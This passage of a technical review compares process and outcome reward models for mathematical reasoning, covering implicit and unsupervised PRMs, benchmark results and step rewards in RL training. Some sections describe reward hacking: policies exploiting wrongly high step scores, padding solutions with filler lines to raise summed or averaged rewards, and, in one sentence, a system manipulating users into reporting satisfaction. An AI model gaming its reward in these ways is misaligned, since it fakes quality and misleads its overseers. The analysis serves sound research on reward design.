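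### Step rewards from labels on whole answers

An implicit PRM needs no step labels at all. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with a language model π and a fixed reference model π_ref, and defines the reward for a whole solution y to problem x as

r(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where β is a constant. Training adjusts π so that this reward is high for solutions with correct answers and low for the rest. One way to do this is to convert r into a probability of correctness and apply the same kind of loss as above, once per solution.

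The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum. The part that belongs to step t is

r_t = β Σ log(π(y_i | x, y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | x, y_<i)),

where the sum runs over the tokens y_i in that step, and y_<i is the text before each token. Suppose that after step 4 of the fraction problem the reference model writes "5x = 6x − 14" with probability 0.3 and "5x = 6x − 7" with probability 0.6, while the trained model writes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, the correct line has a reward of 0.5 × log 2, or +0.35, and the faulty line has one of 0.5 × log(1/3), or −0.55.

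It may seem arbitrary to divide a reward for the whole answer like this, but the running total has a definite meaning. Take any partial solution s and consider every way the reference model might finish it. For each finished solution, exp(r/β) equals π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The reference model writes that solution, given s, with probability π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(s|x). When these are multiplied, π_ref(y|x) cancels, and summing over all the possible endings gives

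average of exp(r(y)/β) = π(s|x) / π_ref(s|x).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the sum of the step rewards up to the end of s. This sum is a kind of value, because it summarises how well the reference model's completions would score, with extra weight on the best ones. Each step's reward is the change in that value. The implicit PRM calculates it directly, while Monte Carlo labelling estimates a similar value by sampling.

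However, the derivation concerns the reward r that the model has learned, which may not match true correctness. If training rewarded lucky answers, or if the solution is unlike the training data, the step rewards will carry the resulting errors. The implicit PRM also derives all its step values from one outside judgement per solution, whereas Monte Carlo estimation checks every completion against the answer key. Even so, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement. Those labels also come from checking final answers, so the result does not show that human step labels would be redundant too.

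*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for any method without step labels. One of its examples, FreePRM, derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dispense with the answer key as well. Their method writes a plus sign after each step before a proposed error and a minus sign after the error itself, then has a language model calculate how probable these signs are. The score for placing the first error at step j is

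log p_j(−) + log p_1(+) + … + log p_(j−1)(+),

where p_t(+) and p_t(−) are the probabilities of the two signs after step t. If there is no proposed error, every step is followed by a plus. This is the logarithm of the earlier formula for the first error, with an ordinary language model supplying the probabilities.

To make the scores more reliable, the method puts several marked solutions in sequence, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM proposes error positions for the whole batch and trains by reinforcement learning to maximize the joint score. But this score can also become very high when every solution has its error marked at the same step, wherever the real errors are, because the pattern is easy to predict. Gadetsky and colleagues apply a correction for this and add a term to the objective that keeps the PRM from settling too early on one answer.

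The language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplied the scores, and a trainable version of it became the PRM. When the original model judged each solution on its own, its score for finding errors (the F1 score explained below) was 29.4 on one set of olympiad problems and 26.6 on another. Training raised these scores to 42.7 and 39.8. When the PRM picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.1%, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for the supervised PRMs. We can't conclude much about any of these PRMs from such a narrow range. Gadetsky and colleagues scored each solution by its last step, which worked marginally better than using the product of the step scores. Since this PRM is supposed to measure correctness, Zhang and colleagues' rule about combining scores doesn't always hold.

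The PRM also worked surprisingly well as a training reward. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model finished training with no sign of reward hacking, while training the same model against a PRM with human labels broke down within 50 iterations. A general model of the same size eventually exploited both PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference. "Unsupervised" here means that nobody labelled the steps or checked the answers. The models being trained, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, still received outside feedback from a larger scorer with 14 billion.

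### How well PRMs find errors

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The PRM usually does this by taking the first step with a score below a threshold. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and three harder sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At least three people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled each solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because the labellers disagreed, so the benchmark leaves out the most disputable cases.

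The labels also show that 3.5% of solutions with correct answers on GSM8K contained a mistake in their reasoning, compared with 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, about half of the solutions that an answer check would have rewarded contained faulty reasoning. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may reason more carefully.

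ProcessBench's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions (a) and accuracy on correct ones (b), or 2ab/(a + b). A PRM that passes everything gets 0. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 4.0% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions and passed 95.0% of the correct ones. Its F1 is 7.7, while the plain average of the two accuracies is about 50.

The next table compares the main kinds of labels. Best-of-8 figures are average accuracy on seven benchmarks, on which majority voting scored 66.2%. PRMs have seven billion parameters unless the table gives another size.

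| Model and labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Implicit PRM (EurusPRM-Stage2) | 31.3 | 62.0 |
| PRM, Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| PRM, language-model judge's labels | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Unsupervised PRM, 14 billion parameters | 48.4 | – |
| PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9 |
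| PRM, judge and Monte Carlo labels in agreement | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| The same, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| ORM, 72 billion parameters | 38.9 | 68.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels found errors better than the PRMs trained on Zhang and colleagues' own data with Monte Carlo or judge labels, even though it had less than a third as many labelled solutions. The human-labelled data also came from a different generator and concentrated on convincing mistakes, so better labels may not fully explain the result. The judge and Monte Carlo labels can be compared more fairly because both were applied to the same solutions. The PRM with Monte Carlo labels scored higher on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but much lower on Omni-MATH (19.8 against 36.1), where it passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the PRM with judge labels. We would expect this gap if completions of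 hard problems often fail even after correct steps.

Best-of-8 selection almost reverses the ranking, although the differences are small and none of the single-source PRMs beat a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that selection counts only the final answer, so a PRM's result doesn't suffer if it accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step, but may suffer if it rejects one. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found 3.8% of the errors, and the one trained on human labels found 38.2%. In four public PRMs, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score at the last step, which normally contains the answer, so these PRMs seem to work largely as ORMs. Similarly, the 72-billion-parameter ORM almost matches the best PRM at selecting answers but is far worse at locating errors.

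The PRM trained on agreed labels also outscored the much larger model that judged its training data. That model scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself. Some of the PRM's advantage presumably comes from the Monte Carlo labels, which contain information from the answer key that the judge did not have. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, scored 87.9 as a judge, well above the best PRM in the table. Later reasoning models probably score higher.

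More recent PRMs of similar size have improved only modestly on the best of these scores. Pisano and Navigli added their planning data to three training sets, and it helped most where the original labels were weakest. F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.0 with Math-Shepherd's labels, from 60.6 to 62.9 with human labels, and from 73.5 to 73.6 with agreed labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports that the Qwen team's PRM still had the best overall result, although the new method beat it by 4.2% on MATH. A PRM trained on provisional labels had a very low F1.

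PRMBench tests a wider range of faults. As *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it, a language model alters solutions to introduce specific errors, and people check the results. The error types fall under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, which roughly cover redundant steps, invalid steps and subtler faults such as missing conditions. The solutions come from PRM800K, so Pisano and Navigli left out PRMs trained on that dataset. The Qwen team's seven-billion-parameter PRM scored 65.5, the average of an F1 of 91.5 on correct reasoning and only 39.4 on faulty reasoning. Adding planning data raised the score to 67.5.

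PRMs trained on mathematics are also much weaker in other subjects. Pisano and Navigli tested this with MR-Ben, a benchmark for finding the first error in solutions from several fields. The Qwen team's PRM scored 55.5 in mathematics, 36.4 in physics, 23.5 in medicine and 19.0 in logic. Planning data raised the logic score to 24.0 and the medicine score to 26.7, while physics stayed about the same.

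## Do step labels make a better judge of finished solutions?

A PRM and an ORM can both choose among finished solutions, so researchers can compare them by counting how often each picks a correct answer. In the first two studies to do this, DeepMind researchers found little difference in correct answers in 2022, but OpenAI researchers found a clear advantage for the PRM in 2023.

### A near tie on grade-school problems

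Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number. They used two starting policies. They gave the few-shot policy five solved problems in its prompt and no other human-written solutions. They trained the imitation policy on human-written solutions to about 7,100 problems.

Some policies then received further training by expert iteration. In each round, the policy generated 96 solutions to each problem, a rule selected some of them, and the policy learned to imitate those. At test time, the policy again generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a vote weighted by each solution's reward-model score determined the answer.

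| Start | Expert iteration on | Selection at test time | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%), with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Few-shot | Correct answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Few-shot | ORM's choices | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | – | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation | – | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
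| Imitation | – | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation | Correct answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Imitation | Correct answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | ORM's choices | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation | PRM's choices | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The study is best known for finding that outcome and process supervision give similar final-answer error. That finding comes from comparing a few-shot policy trained on correct answers with the imitation policy. Their error rates were 23.5% and 22.3% with a majority vote, and 16.6% and 14.8% with an ORM. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based because the policy learns from written steps, but nobody judged individual steps for any of these four results. Comparing an ORM with a PRM for the same imitation policy tests step labels directly. The PRM lowered the error from 14.8% to 14.1%,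 or by about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

Trace error varied much more. Among few-shot policies trained directly on correct answers, the lowest trace error was 12.4%, compared with 3.4% to 3.8% for the best pipelines. In one example of such an error, the problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A policy trained on correct answers worked out six masks a day, then doubled that because "there are 2 days in a day", and still reached the right answer of 12.

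These percentages are rough. Two people checked 200 correct-answer solutions from each pipeline and often disagreed about subtle mistakes. The low end of each range includes only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the high end includes those in which either did. The 12.4% is the average of about 4 faulty solutions out of 200 and about 46. For the imitation policy with a PRM, the counts are about 1 and 13. The few-shot policy did worse by either standard, so that difference is probably real. The difference between 4.4% with an ORM and 3.5% with a PRM is about two solutions, too few to support a conclusion.

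The table also contradicts a summary claim in the paper that every model trained directly on final answers had high trace error. The imitation policy trained on correct answers had a trace error of only 3.7% when an ORM selected its solutions. Learning from human-written solutions first seems to have kept the error low.

### An outcome model that checks steps

One reason for the near tie is that the ORM had largely learned to judge individual steps, as a PRM does. It gave a score after every step, and was trained to predict at each one whether the solution would eventually reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with both kinds of label on 162 solutions. The predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

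Part of this difference is unsurprising. If a solution first goes wrong at step 5, its outcome label at step 3 is already "incorrect", and the ORM would have to foresee the mistake to match it. But the pattern also held at the last step, where the two labels differ only when wrong steps lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely help a solution reach the right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

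Reward-model scores also helped identify which problems to leave unanswered. When the imitation policy declined the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The reduction was about fivefold with either an ORM or a PRM, but only about threefold for the few-shot policy trained on correct answers.

### Training the policy on the judges' choices

Expert iteration also tested the judges' choices as training data. Greedy decoding shows the effect most directly, because the policy generates a single solution from the most probable token at each step, leaving no judge to select among solutions afterwards. The imitation policy started with an error rate of 41.1%. Training on solutions with correct answers lowered it to 35.0%, on the PRM's choices to 34.4%, and on the ORM's choices to 31.2%. The few-shot policy's error rate fell from 54.3% to 36.4%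 with correct answers and to 31.5% with the ORM's choices.

An ORM can provide a better training signal than the final answers it learned from. Uesato and colleagues suggest that this is because the ORM passes over solutions that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The few-shot policy's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, which fits this explanation. The ORM was also more selective. For the imitation policy, it kept the highest-scoring of 96 solutions, whereas the answer check kept a correct solution at random.

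The ORM and PRM selected solutions in different ways, so the PRM's weaker result does not show that models learn less from step labels. The ORM compared whole solutions, while the PRM compared 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best, and repeated this until the solution was finished. At test time, stepwise selection raised final-answer error by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Often all 96 candidates for a step contained the same mistake, while whole solutions varied more. The researchers also used test-set error to choose the best of the five training rounds, so all the results after expert iteration are slightly optimistic.

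### A clear lead on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues left the policy unchanged and studied only the judge. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and reward models fine-tuned from GPT-4 picked one solution per problem. The PRM's pick was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM led regardless of how many solutions it chose from, and its lead grew as that number rose.

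The researchers repeated the test on recent AP exams, which are college-level exams for American high-school students, and on the AMC10 and AMC12 mathematics competitions. All of these were released after the pretraining data was collected. The test used 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM (%) | ORM (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
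| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM beat the majority vote overall only because of the competition questions. On the 150 AP questions, it scored about 72%, below the majority vote's 77% and the PRM's 84%.

However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions to each problem. The PRM's human-labelled set was about a tenth of that size and shared no solutions with it. Because of how the researchers chose solutions to label, only 14% of those in the PRM's set reached the correct answer. An ORM trained on that set alone would have been trained to judge nearly every solution wrong. Lightman and colleagues tried adding random solutions to balance the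 set, but this did not improve the ORM. The large-scale test therefore compares the best PRM and the best ORM they could build, and the selection of examples may account for some of the gap.

### The same solutions with different labels

To isolate the labels, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment on models that had used about 200 times less computing in pretraining. Human labels for enough solutions would have cost too much, so the large PRM acted as the labeller. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three reward models on each set. They differed only in the labels:

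- An answer check marked the whole solution right or wrong.
- The large PRM marked the whole solution right if it accepted every step, and wrong otherwise.
- The large PRM marked each step up to the first one it rejected.

The large PRM rejected any step it rated more than 20% likely to be bad. Its step labels and whole-solution labels both came from these judgements. The two kinds of label gave the same information about a correct solution, and for a faulty one the step labels added only the location of the first error. Comparing them comes close to changing the density of feedback while keeping its source fixed.

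When the reward models picked the best of 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did clearly better at every training set size. Training on the large PRM's whole-solution labels also worked noticeably better than training on answer checks, presumably because the PRM rejected solutions that reached the right answer by wrong working. The advantage of step labels over ordinary outcome training therefore came both from removing lucky answers from the positive labels and from locating the error.

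The experiment may still overstate the benefit of step labels. The small PRM learned to copy a large PRM, whose labels are probably more consistent than those of many different people. But the final score depended only on correct answers, so copying the large PRM helped only to the extent that its judgements were sound.

### Why the two results differ

The amount of step-labelled data seems to explain most of the disagreement. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, while their ORM was trained on about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 problems. Because they had so few labelled solutions, they started the PRM from the ORM's weights and trained it at a twentieth of the learning rate. Their PRM was therefore a lightly modified version of the ORM it was compared with, and that ORM's predictions already matched most of the step labels.

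Lightman and colleagues, who had 75,000 labelled solutions, also attribute the disagreement mainly to scale. In their small-scale experiment, a small amount of process supervision matched a much larger amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as the datasets grew. They take the DeepMind result to show that process supervision reaches the same accuracy with less data. This reading is too generous because the DeepMind PRM built on what the ORM had learned from its much larger dataset.

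A stronger base model is a less convincing explanation, because step labels also helped the small OpenAI models, although a large model supplied those labels. Harder problems do not explain the difference by themselves. When Lightman and colleagues divided the MATH problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them, the PRM outperformed the ORM in every fifth. On the easiest fifth, the ORM became slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, because they included more wrong ones that it could score too highly.

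Difficulty may still matter because it makes answer checking less reliable. Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind correct answers about five times as often on MATH as on GSM8K, so an ORM's training data from MATH contains many more faulty solutions labelled as correct. The small-scale experiment supports this explanation for part of the gap, since better whole-solution labels improved the ORM but did not bring it level with the PRM.

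The two studies also used the scores differently. DeepMind added up the scores of solutions that shared an answer and chose the answer with the largest total. Suppose 40 of 96 solutions reach the right answer and 25 share one wrong answer. An ORM that gives them average scores of 0.6 and 0.5 produces totals of 24 and 12.5. A much better PRM, with averages of 0.8 and 0.2, produces totals of 32 and 5, so it chooses the same answer. Best-of-N selection takes the single highest-scoring solution, so one overrated wrong solution is enough to produce a wrong answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that best-of-N works best with few samples, while score-weighted voting works best with more. Weighted voting brought no noticeable gain for Lightman and colleagues' PRM, though.

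Neither study repeated the GSM8K comparison with more step labels, so the relative weight of these explanations remains uncertain.

### Matched judges outside mathematics

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained ORMs and PRMs from the same base models and compared two ways of producing a score. A discriminative model outputs a number directly. A generative model first writes out a check of the solution, then assigns a probability to "Yes" as the verdict. Its score is that probability averaged over several written checks. A generative ORM judges the solution as a whole, while a generative PRM judges each step and stops at the first one it marks as wrong.

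In mathematics, the discriminative PRM picked correct solutions more often than the discriminative ORM, as in the OpenAI study. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the discriminative ORM did worse than a majority vote. Both generative models did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. But the training solutions came from PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues had avoided training an ORM on that set alone because most of its answers are wrong. This imbalance may have exaggerated the discriminative PRM's lead.

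The lead disappeared on MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-choice questions in 14 fields including law, health and history. The discriminative ORM and PRM performed about equally, the generative PRM fell behind, and the generative ORM did best overall. The pattern held when the base model was changed, and the generative ORM also led on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Label quality is one likely cause. People labelled the mathematics steps and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps in the other fields, whereas the ORMs could use the answer key. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM's accuracy fell sharply. A ten-choice test also suits ORMs, because a random guess is right one time in ten and a judge is not penalised for accepting a lucky one.

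Longer solutions were harder for PRMs to judge. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and rejects a solution when it rejects any step, it accepts 89% of correct solutions with six steps but only 36% of those with fifty. More generally, Lee and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how large and how closely related the step errors are, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a limit that does not depend on length.

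Their evidence across fields only partly supports this. They correlated each judge's improvement over a majority vote with the average solution length in each field. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the discriminative one. The ORMs had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40. With 14 fields, only the generative PRM's correlation is stronger than chance would likely produce.

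The generative PRM also had a problem with its training data. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example checks, and the researchers kept only those that matched the known labels. An ORM's check had to match one label, but a PRM's had to match every step label up to the first error. If QwQ-32B matched 95% of step labels, a check would have a 77% chance of passing with five labels to match and a 21% chance with thirty. The filter therefore removed long solutions, so the generative PRM was trained on few of the kind used in the test. It had about 94,000 training checks outside mathematics, compared with 172,000 for the generative ORM. Relaxing the filter and correcting the labels with a newer model kept more checks but did not improve the results.

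### When a solution corrects itself

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to correct its own mistakes. Most PRMs learn from labels that treat everything after the first error as wrong, so they tend to reject a solution even after it has recovered. Lee and colleagues found that PRMs were particularly bad at judging the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made ORMs better at judging these solutions and PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned the labelling rule more thoroughly.

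Lee and colleagues interpret these solutions as recoveries, but some contain an uncorrected error and reach the right answer by luck. This test penalises a PRM for rejecting a lucky solution, even though anyone concerned with trace error would want it rejected. The ORMs became much less accurate when the researchers replaced the steps before the answer with steps from other solutions, so they had not simply memorised which answers were right. They seem to use the working as evidence about the answer without requiring every line to be correct.

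One way to handle this conflict is to train on both kinds of label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested this by selecting among 8 to 128 solutions to MATH problems from six generators. Adding outcome labels to an existing PRM raised its average accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the paper's method of combining them reached 74.4%. That method slightly outperformed the Qwen team's PRM, which was trained on many more step labels. The gains are small, but they suggest that step labels and outcome labels contain partly different information.

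### Judges that reason

Generative judges can also use more compute on a difficult solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) does this by making a PRM extend its written check. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the generative ORM took over a hundred times as long per solution as a discriminative model.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) also found an advantage for written checks, in judging translations of problems from ordinary language into formal logic. A generative judge scored a good translation above a bad one 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the best way of combining a PRM's step scores. But when a further-trained version of the generative judge had to pick one of eight translations of the same problem, it succeeded only 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a random pick. Some of the judge's apparent skill may have come from recognising easy problems, which does not help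 it choose between translations of the same problem.

General reasoning models can be good judges without any training on step labels. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), several models chose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem. Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, picked a correct solution 72.6% of the time, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 50.4% of the time. Qwen3-4B may have solved many of the problems itself and looked for a matching answer. *GenSelect* (2025) cites evidence that models find errors more easily when they compare solutions side by side. But comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, since 8 solutions make 28 pairs and 128 make 8,128.

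The PRM's original advantage therefore holds up best in mathematics, with short solutions and careful human labels. It is less clear whether it holds for current reasoning models. Lee and colleagues took their solutions mostly from ordinary instruction-tuned models, which write shorter working and correct themselves less often than reasoning models do. Their results give reason to expect PRMs to struggle with longer reasoning, but the team did not test this on the strongest reasoning models.

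Reasoning models might also judge their own solutions. Feng et al. (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, had models score and rank their own attempts, which improved accuracy, especially with many attempts. On difficult problems, however, fewer than 10% of the solutions the models accepted were correct. Their judgments may still be useful, because correct solutions to such problems are rare. For example, if 1% of attempts are correct and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, about 8% of the accepted solutions will be correct, which is eight times the original rate.

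## Does rewarding each step train a better model?

A PRM that is good at choosing among finished solutions may still be a poor reward for training. Best-of-N selection uses the PRM's scores to choose among solutions the policy has already written, while training uses them to change what the policy writes next. Suppose a PRM overrates one kind of faulty solution that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. In a best-of-8 test, such a solution would appear among the samples for fewer than one problem in a thousand. A training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million rollouts, would include about 530 of them at that rate, and the rate would rise because each one earns a high reward that makes the next more likely.

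*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a process reward model (PRM) by its effect on the policy it trains. The earliest evidence of this kind comes from Uesato and colleagues, whose policies learned no more from solutions chosen by a PRM than from solutions chosen by an outcome reward model (ORM). But those policies only imitated the chosen solutions, whereas reinforcement learning can use the step scores directly.

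### From step scores to updates

*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores every step of every rollout in a group. The algorithm normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later step in the same rollout.

Suppose a group has two rollouts on the fraction problem, a correct one and the one that goes wrong at step 5. The PRM gives 0.9 to each sound line and 0.1 to the last two lines of the faulty solution. The scores have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so normalizing them turns 0.9 into +0.45 and 0.1 into −2.24.

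| Step | Correct rollout: score | Correct rollout: advantage | Faulty rollout: score | Faulty rollout: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +2.68 | 0.9 | −2.68 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +2.24 | 0.9 | −3.13 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +1.79 | 0.9 | −3.58 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.9 | −4.02 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.89 | 0.1 | −4.47 |
| 6 | 0.9 | +0.45 | 0.1 | −2.24 |

With an answer check, every token in the correct rollout would have an advantage of +1 and every token in the faulty one −1. Step scores put the largest penalty on step 5, where the error is, but they also penalise the correct steps before it. If both rollouts share their first four steps, the two updates to step 4 add up to −2.68, whereas with an answer check they would cancel. This happens because the formula compares every step with one average for the whole group rather than with what usually follows from that point in a solution.

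Step scores are most attractive on hard problems, where every answer in a group may be wrong. A PRM can still score a rollout that goes wrong in its second line differently from one that goes wrong in its last.

### How filler earns reward

If step scores are added up and every score is positive, a solution gets a higher total by having more steps. Six lines at 0.9 total 5.4 and ten total 9, even if the four extra lines only restate the question. Subtracting the group mean reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the correct rollout above gains four harmless lines that also score 0.9, the advantage of its first line rises from +2.68 to +3.78. The opposite can happen when most steps score below the mean, because each further line then lowers the total, which rewards the policy for stopping early.

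Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but a model can still offset a mistake by adding filler. A six-line solution with five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 averages 0.77. Adding ten harmless lines that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.85, even though the mistake is still there.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a related problem that motivated a method called PURE. A PRM's scores are imperfect, so adding up all the later ones also adds up their errors, and the policy can exploit steps whose scores are wrongly high. PURE transforms the step scores before using them and combines them with a verifiable reward. A transformation can help, for example, by making the value of a partial solution depend only on its worst remaining step, so that extra good steps cannot raise it.

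Rewarding progress, meaning the change in the chance of success at each step, also removes the incentive to add filler, if the estimates of that chance are accurate.

### Gains in mathematics

*DeepSeekMath* compared the step version of GRPO with the ordinary version on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the step version performed better on both benchmarks. Both versions used learned rewards that ultimately came from answer checks, so the comparison changed the density of the feedback but not its source. The gain was small, and *Rewarding Progress* puts it at 1–2%. The experiment did not test GRPO with a direct answer check, which later became the standard method. A learned outcome reward model makes mistakes that an answer check does not, so it may be an easier baseline to beat.

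To keep a policy from outgrowing its reward model, the same researchers ran a separate experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained the reward model further on new solutions from the current policy, mixed with 10% of the older data, then continued training the policy. Two rounds of this improved performance significantly, with most of the gain in the first.

Setlur and colleagues found a much larger benefit from step rewards, which they attribute to measuring progress with a different model from the one being trained. They call this other model the prover. The reward for a step combines the policy's own chance of reaching the right answer with the change in the prover's chance:

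Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a).

Here s is the problem and the solution so far, a is the next step, and π is the policy. Q^π is the policy's chance of success after that step, A^μ is how much the step changes the prover μ's chance of success, and α is the weight given to that change.

Setlur and colleagues show that if the policy is its own prover, adding the extra term gives the same expected update as outcome reward alone. Outcome training already favours steps that raise the policy's chance of success, because rollouts containing those steps earn more reward on average. A step-level estimate could still make the update less noisy.

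A prover that is too strong doesn't help either, because it can reach the answer from almost any partial solution. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%. If the prover takes the best of four attempts by the policy, its chance of success rises from 34% to 59%, a change of 25 percentage points. If it takes the best of 32, its chance rises from 97% to nearly 100%, so the step seems to make little difference. A very weak prover fails both before and after the step. Useful provers are in between and can be weaker than the policy.

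The main training experiment used Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on the MATH problems. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned both models on worked solutions and then on a filtered set of the models' own solutions. Training with progress rewards raised accuracy by a further 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Both gains were more than 7% larger than those from outcome reward alone, and the models reached the accuracy of outcome training about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though both surpassed it after a few updates.

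Progress rewards also helped the smaller model find a wider range of correct solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, it solved over 7% more problems after training with progress rewards than after training with outcome rewards. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues explain that outcome training lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, whereas progress rewards can preserve a good step that the model has not yet learned to build on.

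These results are the strongest evidence here that step rewards can improve a policy, but besides being denser, the feedback drew on many additional answer checks. The researchers first trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress from sampled completions whose answers had been checked. The sixfold speed-up compares iterations of reinforcement learning, so the whole procedure didn't necessarily use a sixth of the compute.

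### Retraining the PRM as the policy changes

A fixed PRM learns from one set of solutions, and the policy may soon write very different ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes PRIME (Cui et al., 2025), which addresses this by updating an implicit PRM throughout training. The implicit PRM, introduced in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, needs only labels for whole answers, so each new batch of rollouts can train both the policy and the PRM.

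The policy generates several solutions, or rollouts, for a problem, and an answer check labels each one right or wrong. These labels train the implicit PRM, which then supplies a reward for every token. PRIME adds up the later token rewards and combines them with the reward from the answer check. It compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average of the other seven is 1/7 for a correct rollout, so the outcome part of its advantage is 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86. For an incorrect rollout, the average is 2/7, so the outcome part is 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29.

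Retraining the PRM lets PRIME correct some kinds of reward hacking. If the policy starts producing text that the PRM overrates but that leads to wrong answers, the next answer checks mark those answers wrong, and the PRM can learn to score the text lower. Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck remains a problem because it passes the answer check. PRIME's token rewards also contain no outside information about where an error is.

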